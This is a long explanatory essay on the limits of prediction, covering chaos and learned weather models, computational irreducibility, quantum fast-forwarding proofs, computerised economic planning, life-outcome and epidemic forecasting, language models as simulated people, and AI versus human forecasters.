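Suppose that a forecast begins with a small error δ that grows at a steady rate λ, so that after a time *t* it is δ × *e*^(λ*t*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting δ × *e*^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the horizon:

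*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ. If the doubling time is 1.5 days, an error of 0.1°C grows to 3.2°C in five doublings, or 7.5 days. Measuring the starting temperature ten times more accurately delays this by about five days. Measuring it a million times more accurately delays it by only about 20 doublings, or 30 days.

The horizon also depends on the growth rate of errors, which has to come from observations or models. The theory that predictability must eventually decay "says nothing about the rate of decay", wrote Edward Lorenz (1975), the meteorologist whose work in the 1960s made chaos famous. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the often-quoted two-week limit to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. They measured a doubling time of about one day in GraphCast. Measurements a million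 times more accurate would extend the horizon by 100 days at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one.

### When better measurement stops helping

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might not follow the formula, under which better measurements always extend the forecast a little. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his reasoning. A low-pressure system contains clouds, and the clouds contain turbulent eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the whole system double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Errors at small scales also spread to larger ones. Lorenz concluded that such a system may have a finite forecast horizon, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

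Palmer illustrates this with a model that forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead and whose only errors come from the size of its grid cells. Suppose that each time modellers halve the cells, errors at the new smallest scale grow twice as fast as at the previous one. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

If each halving takes 16 times as much computation, ten halvings take about a trillion times as much and leave the forecast ten minutes short of 14 days. The factor of ½ is illustrative, but any fixed factor below 1 gives a finite total.

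Researchers disagree about how well this describes the real atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz based the calculation on an equation for two-dimensional flow. In ensemble simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors were largest at the largest scales. Such errors may often spoil a forecast before the smallest eddies matter, and better measurements can still reduce them. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

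Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations strictly have a finite prediction horizon, and connected the question to the prize problem about these equations. The blowup proofs of 2026 concern specially constructed flows, so they don't show that ordinary weather has a finite prediction horizon.

### Learned models and the butterfly effect

Learned models are fast enough to run thousands of experiments on predictability, but these experiments are only useful if tiny errors grow in the models as they do in the atmosphere. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and ICON, a German physics-based model. As Palmer describes, they ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the pairs drifted apart at similar speeds in both models.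 When the differences were 1,000 times smaller, they grew very rapidly in ICON, beginning at the smallest scales, but not in Pangu-Weather.

Anyone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate the value of better measurements would overestimate it. The model's errors double about once a day, so making the initial errors 1,000 times smaller would seem to extend the forecast by ten days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that Selz and Craig have since found the same fault in models of very different designs, including GenCast, Aurora and NeuralGCM.

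Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They used a toy model of the atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained networks of identical design on records of it that varied in completeness. In networks trained on every variable at the shortest time step, errors grew explosively. But these networks' forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer steps.

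Huawei trained separate Pangu-Weather networks for different time steps, and they show a similar trade-off. The network with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one with one-hour steps comes much closer to ICON's error growth, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. Part of this loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, which gives the network's own errors more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without carrying the fast-growing errors in the small motions.

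The researchers also trained networks to run backwards and work out past weather from today's. These were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast network. Running the physical equations backwards is practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences and reversing them magnifies every small error. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

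Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test how accurate a forecast could be from the best possible starting state. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather of the following 14 days. They then repeatedly worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would reduce the error. The ten-day forecast error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the starting state. In 61 cases they used 32 days of later weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

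Nobody can issue such a forecast, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. The method also adjusts roughly ten million numbers, so it can compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, errors fell by 21% for Pangu-Weather and 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved data, but the gap suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

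Vonich and Hakim still think their results are easiest to explain if the atmosphere's large-scale motion is predictable for at least 30 days. The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues is a reason for caution, because GraphCast probably lacks the explosive error growth that would set the limit on predictability. A starting state chosen with hindsight might also compensate for small disturbances that no one could have measured at the time.

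### One path or the odds

Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of a system's exact path but may still allow forecasts of its averages. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then about 0.54, then about 0.99. Each step doubles a small error on average, so two starting numbers that agree to nine decimal places lead to unrelated values after about 30 steps. Yet for almost any starting number, the values over many steps average about ½, and about a third of them are below ¼.

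Forecasters can similarly estimate the odds of a storm when they can't tell whether it will happen. Palmer reports that relief agencies now send food, water and medicine when an ensemble's probability of extreme weather exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2050, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the difference depends on sunlight and not on the exact state of today's air.

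The accuracy of these odds depends on the model. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, its ensemble may stay too close together and make the forecast look more certain than it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this concern about forecasts that learned models make several weeks ahead, where the growth of small differences matters most.

### Rules that have to run step by step

Chaos limits prediction when we don't know the starting state exactly. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes a limit that remains even when we know the starting state and the rules perfectly. His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the previous one.

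Some of these rules have a shortcut. Suppose a cell turns black if it or either of its neighbours was black. A single black cell becomes three, then five, then seven, so we can calculate that there will be 2,000,001 black cells after a million steps without running the automaton.

Wolfram's rule 30 is almost as simple. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell produces the rows 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, and continues with no obvious pattern. Finding its colour after a million steps by applying the rule means computing about a trillion cells.

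Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that there is no way to "outrun" a system like this, and calls this property computational irreducibility. His argument depends on a broad hypothesis, not a theorem, that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. If that is true, neither a brain nor an AI can systematically perform more sophisticated computations than the system it is trying to predict.

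In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram uses it to argue that AI will never answer every scientific question. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour to see whether it could predict the second half of each from the first without applying the rule. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple but only roughly right where it was complicated, and further training seemed unlikely to help much. A larger network might do better, since this one had about 800,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 37 million in the version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used. Wolfram acknowledges that an AI that can write and run code could also just apply the rule, though that is not a shortcut.

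A system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when its details are irreducible, so irreducibility is an obstacle only when the answer depends on those details. No computer could follow every molecule of air in a room, but a short formula gives the pressure. Wolfram accepts this and calls such cases "pockets of computational reducibility". He thinks there are infinitely many of them, that most science takes place inside them, and that AI can help find more. Learned weather models seem to have found one, since they forecast the movement of storms without computing every gust.

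### Proofs for quantum systems

Researchers have proved limits of this kind for quantum systems. Fast-forwarding a system means computing its state after a time *t* in a number of steps that grows more slowly than *t*. Some systems allow this. An ideal pendulum, for example, repeats the same motion, so its position after a billion swings is as easy to calculate as its position after one. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) mentions certain quantum spin systems that also have shortcuts.

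Dominic Berry and colleagues showed in 2007 that no method can fast-forward every quantum system in a large class. Their proof, summarised in *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023), uses a system whose motion depends on a hidden list of *n* zeros and ones. After a time proportional to *n*, the system's state reveals whether the number of ones is odd or even. Even a quantum computer must consult the list a number of times proportional to *n* to find this out. A faster simulation would find the answer with fewer consultations, which is impossible.

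That proof doesn't rule out saving time by consulting many entries at once. Chia and colleagues therefore constructed systems for which parallel computing doesn't help either. Their result needs no unproved assumptions if the computer can learn about the system only by making queries. If the computer has the system's full description, the result depends on the cryptographic assumption that using more processors can't speed up the repeated application of a scrambling function.

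These proofs concern the hardest systems in a class, and systems in nature might be easier. But Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2026), in *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics*, showed that shortcuts are extremely rare in systems of *n* quantum bits that interact only with nearby ones. For almost all such systems, no number of operations that grows like a fixed power of *n* is enough to produce the state at every future time. Lee and colleagues didn't show that the work keeps growing in proportion to time, so smaller savings may still be possible.

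The same paper makes the reply to Wolfram more precise. If a small region settles into thermal equilibrium, its state stays relatively easy to produce, even while the whole system's state becomes exponentially complicated. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why nothing interesting seems to happen after a system reaches equilibrium. Observers can measure only small parts of the system, and the complexity doesn't show up there.

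### Whether machines can model complex systems at all

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, a much stronger conclusion than Wolfram's. They reason that such an AI would have to emulate the human brain, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They hold that nobody can build such a model of any complex system, including the brain.

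The last premise applies to simulation generally. By complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith mean systems that take in energy, change their parts, depend on their surroundings and behave chaotically. They don't think faster computers will help, because a computer can only run a model, and an adequate model of these systems can't be obtained.

Their latest version of the argument, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concentrates on systems in which the average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time. They borrow the physicist Ole Peters's example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average holding grows by 5% a round, so if players start with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 50 cents. A model that predicts the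 average correctly is therefore wrong about almost every player. Landgrebe and Smith add that a learned model is reliable only if future data resemble its training data, which is not guaranteed in complex systems.

The weather is a good test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument against simulation, because they count all of inanimate nature as complex. Learned simulators forecast the weather days ahead, often better than the methods experts used before. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith called a weather forecast a "partial emulation", and they still accept that partial models can work. This concession greatly weakens their argument, since people can decide whether to evacuate a town without a complete copy of the atmosphere.

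Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, similarly points out that people, too, cope with hurricanes using rough and often faulty approximations. Simon distinguishes copying one hurricane from modelling how hurricanes behave in general. By analogy, a human-level AI would have to be intelligent, but it wouldn't have to reproduce anyone's brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

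An earlier argument of this kind has failed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today. Learned models need only about 40 years of data, partly because they learn general patterns in how weather changes and can apply them across regions. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Six weeks after the date on their paper, Claude and Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was not in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics isn't a complex system in their sense.

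Their warning about changing systems still holds despite these objections. For example, FourCastNet failed with the strongest hurricanes and NeuralGCM failed with a much warmer sea, and running either model for longer would not have corrected these failures. But the amount of change a model can handle varies from system to system, and researchers can measure it, so these failures don't prove anything about all machines.

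### Limits that people share

Landgrebe and Smith say that people, unlike machines, can respond adequately to such unpredictable processes without preparation. Simon doubts that individuals cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes this way. A human forecaster with the same measurements faces the same chaos as a machine, so chaos limits a machine's accuracy without giving people an advantage. If errors double every 1.5 days, a machine with half its rivals' starting error can forecast 1.5 days further ahead than they can, wherever the ultimate limit on forecasting lies.

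Irreducibility favours machines even more. A person who worked out one cell of rule 30 every second would need more than 30,000 years to reach the millionth row, while a computer that worked out a billion a second would need about 17 minutes. If Wolfram is right that the rule has no shortcut, the person can't close that gap by finding a cleverer method.

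## Epidemics, economies and societies

Weather models use equations that physicists trust. Nobody has such equations for economies or epidemics, which involve people who learn, disagree and change their plans. People may even change their plans because of a forecast. Some economists have still hoped that a large enough computer could run an economy better than markets do.

### Planning an economy by computer

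In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich expressed production planning as what is now called a linear programme. The planner chooses how much of each good to make to get the highest total value without using more of any resource than is available. Suppose a workshop has 90 hours of labour and 100 metres of cloth. A coat takes three hours and two metres, and a shirt takes one hour and two metres. If a coat is worth two shirts, the best plan is 20 coats and 30 shirts, which uses all the labour and cloth.

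Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long the same calculation would take for the whole Soviet economy, which made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. A thousand places make 12 billion variables. For *n* variables and *m* constraints, the best guarantee that Shalizi, a statistician, knew of was a number of steps proportional to

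(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If *m* grows in step with *n*, a thousand times more variables take about 30 billion times more steps. Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could solve the problem with 12 million variables in one second. The full plan would then take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

Counting the steps directly gives a much worse figure. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* puts the speed of China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the November 2026 list, at about 2.2 billion billion operations a second. If the plan takes *n*^3.5 operations, where *n* is the number of variables, LineShine would need 2.7 billion years. But the same formula gives a month for 12 million variables, and Shalizi reported that commercial software solved problems of that size on a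 desktop in a few minutes. The formula sets an upper limit that covers even the hardest cases, and it badly overestimates the work for ordinary ones.

In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear programme with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 graphics chips. Their method starts with a rough plan and a rough price for each resource. It raises the price of any resource that the plan overuses, adjusts the quantities, and repeats. Each round takes little computation if most variables appear in only a few constraints.

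So size alone no longer rules out a plan with 12 billion variables. But Deza and colleagues generated their largest problem artificially, and each of its variables appeared in only three constraints on average. The same method failed on a benchmark problem with just 32 million variables. More chips don't always help either. On a shipping problem, four chips took slightly longer than one to do the same 4,000 rounds because they had to exchange results.

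A real economy may be one of the harder cases. Every industry needs labour, so a planner can't split the problem into separate parts. Fixed costs add to the difficulty because they force yes-or-no choices. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even when nearly empty, so the planner has to decide whether to fly at all. Millions of such choices turn a linear programme into the kind of problem that can be NP-hard.

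Some socialists replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already found a fast method. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, answered that Cockshott's method only adds up the resources a plan requires, after somebody has done the hard part of deciding what to make and how to make it.

The best plan also depends on values that the computer must be given. If a coat in the workshop is worth four shirts instead of two, the best plan is 30 coats and no shirts. A planner who spent one second choosing the value of each of 12 billion goods would need 380 years, and citizens would disagree with many of the choices. The planner also needs to know what every factory can do. Shalizi pointed out that managers have reasons to lie about this, a problem that has no good mathematical remedy.

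### Knowledge that nobody has collected

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) raises the more general objection that the information needed for planning exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of many people. Hayek granted that if a planner had all of it, the problem would be "purely one of logic". One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in place and quality.

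Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek thought that even a single mind directing the whole economy would need something like prices to avoid reworking the entire plan after every change. Deza's method finds the best plan by adjusting prices, which supports Hayek on this point. But the method requires a complete list of resources and techniques, which Hayek denied anyone could obtain.

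Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI would weaken this objection. Cameras, sales records and language models can capture much of what only a shopkeeper used to know, and AI can process far more of it than a human manager. They make the second point with a model of a firm that has *N* branches, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a branch manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is then more efficient whenever

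λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If there are 100 branches, α is 0.1 and headquarters can follow ten branches, coordination would have to make effort 11 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination would have to make effort just over 10% more valuable.

Their examples come from retailing. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These cases show that computers can centralise decisions inside a firm. They are much weaker evidence that computers could do the same for a whole economy, because a firm can judge its plans by profit, using prices set outside the firm.

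Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts even the claim about firms. A café chain's headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, such as how to manage marketing and supply chains. AI could give that knowledge to the owner of a single café, who might then no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also has reservations about drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm.

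Another reply is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist yet. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita launched one in 1979 anyway, and people found they wanted it. More data on what customers said would not have helped. An AI could launch products and see what sells, but it would then be learning by trial, as an entrepreneur does, and only as fast as customers responded, rather than by calculation. Kelly makes the same point about laboratory research in his objection to "thinkism".

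The essay is less convincing when it argues that AI can never acquire unspoken skills, such as a bank manager's sense that a borrower is hiding something. It admits that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that instruction alone could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the company calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and says a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble collecting it as a central planner.

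### Predicting how a life will go

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of how much extensive data about people help to predict their lives. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 1999. Interviewers visited when the child was one, three, five and nine, and recorded nearly 13,000 variables. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been short of money for necessities. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

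The best entries did only slightly better than the baseline, a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was the outcome at age nine or a closely related measure.

They were not very accurate either. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. R² measures squared error, so a score of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for everyone.

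The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. The median improvement over a regression on one variable was 0.01, and the single-variable regression did better for 31% of the outcomes.

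The few successes needed little computation. Predictions of the child's height at 15 reached an R² of 0.62, but a regression using only the child's sex and height percentile at nine did equally well. Other predictable outcomes included weight, household income and whether the parents were married to each other. Measures that combined several survey questions were easier to predict than single answers, probably because some of the random variation cancels out.

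The models may have predicted poorly because they had too few examples, since the study has more variables than families. In that case more data would help. Or the variables may lack the information needed to predict the outcomes, however many families there are. For example, a death in the family when a child is 12 can change the child's grades, and no survey at age nine could have recorded it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They concluded that people who make important decisions should expect such predictions to be inaccurate even as AI improves.

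Countries that keep records on everyone can rule out a shortage of examples as the reason for poor predictions. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes life2vec, a model that learned from the records of six million Danes and found patterns that help predict deaths and other outcomes. But *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and the register contained nothing comparable.

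Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data. LifeSentence takes a related approach, training an existing language model on people's histories written out as text. These methods may need fewer examples, but they can't recover events that happen after the last survey.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Epidemics are easier to forecast in one respect, because the numbers cover millions of people and individual chance events mostly average out. Computers can simulate how a virus spreads from person to person, but the result depends heavily on how people behave. Suppose each infected person infects 1.3 others and each round of infection takes five days. After 30 days, there are 4.8 times as many new cases per round. If people cut their contacts by a fifth, each infects only 1.04 others, and new cases per round rise by 27% over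 the same period.

During the pandemic, many American research groups submitted weekly forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble became the usual baseline because few groups could consistently outperform it.

In 2025 Google tested whether AI could write better forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, by Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, describes a system that searches among programs written by a language model, much as AlphaEvolve does. For COVID-19, the system scored each program on how well it predicted hospital admissions in past weeks. Fourteen of the programs did better than the Hub's ensemble over the 2024–25 season. Most of these programs combined methods from two existing forecasting models.

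This is a strong baseline, unlike many in fluid simulation. But the comparison was retrospective, because Google's researchers ran their programs after the season ended, whereas the Hub's teams had forecast before anyone knew the results. Even if each program sees only earlier data, people who try many programs on a finished season may keep the ones that happen to suit it. The gain also came from better use of statistics that hospitals had already reported, and the system did not have to work out how people would react to a new disease.

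People may also react to the forecast. Suppose 10,000 patients would enter hospital next month if nobody changed their behaviour, but people become careful enough to prevent one admission for every two in the published forecast. A forecast of 10,000 would then lead to only 5,000 admissions, while a forecast of 6,667 would come true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and that may change from one wave of infections to the next. A forecast that turns out to be wrong can still be useful if it led people to prevent a disaster.

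### Language models as simulated people

If simulations are missing human behaviour, one idea is to have language models imitate people. Park and colleagues tried this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans about their life stories and opinions, for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would.

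The participants answered questions from a large national survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The simulated versions matched their first answers about 69% of the time. The reported accuracy of 85% is 69 divided by 81, which compares the simulations with the participants' own consistency. On the same scale, simulations that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached about 71%. The interviews therefore helped, but much of the accuracy came from those four facts. The match was noticeably weaker in games where people divided real money.

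Later tests with new questions were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University compared people with their simulated versions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation between people. This is close to the median R² that Cantrell and colleagues found for life outcomes. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones. Detailed personal data helped predict who would score higher than whom, but hardly helped predict exact answers or the population's average answer.

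Language models do better at predicting the average effect of an experiment. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the correlation was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained. The model tended to overestimate the size of the effects. Such simulations could help a researcher choose which of 20 messages to test on real people.

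Simulating a society requires more than simulating a survey experiment, in which each person reads a text and answers alone. In a bank run or an epidemic, people react to one another, so a small error in how each simulated person behaves can grow as it does in a chaotic system. If the simulated people are too much alike, as Peng and colleagues found, they may all withdraw their money at once when real people would not, and simulating a million more of them would not correct the error.

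### AI against human forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that good forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy. In chess, by contrast, people were far from the limit, which left machines plenty of room to do better.

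The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Models forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers aren't available to them. Each forecast gets a Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. A well-calibrated forecaster who was equally sure about every question would get those scores by being 91% and 89% sure, respectively. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match the superforecasters around November 2026,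 though the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British startup Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. It outperformed most of the human entrants, but not the best of them.

These results fit the prediction for the models of 2025. GPT-4.5 is now almost two years old, and today's models are far more capable, so we can't judge them by its score. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and machines to end up near the same limit, so a machine would have to forecast much better than the superforecasters to refute them. Some events surprise both people and machines, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did.

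A model that only equalled the best human forecasters could still make many more forecasts. Superforecasters are few and take time over each question, while copies of a model can update thousands of forecasts every hour. For a company that wants to know which of 5,000 suppliers may fail next month, this capacity could matter more than a slightly better Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor chose election forecasting as their example, and it would take a long time to show that AI is better at it. Suppose one forecaster's average score is 0.02 better than another's, but the gap on a single question typically varies by 0.15. It would then take about 200 independent questions to be reasonably sure that the difference isn't luck. Elections held on the same day in one country depend on the same national mood, so 200 such races provide much less evidence than 200 independent questions.
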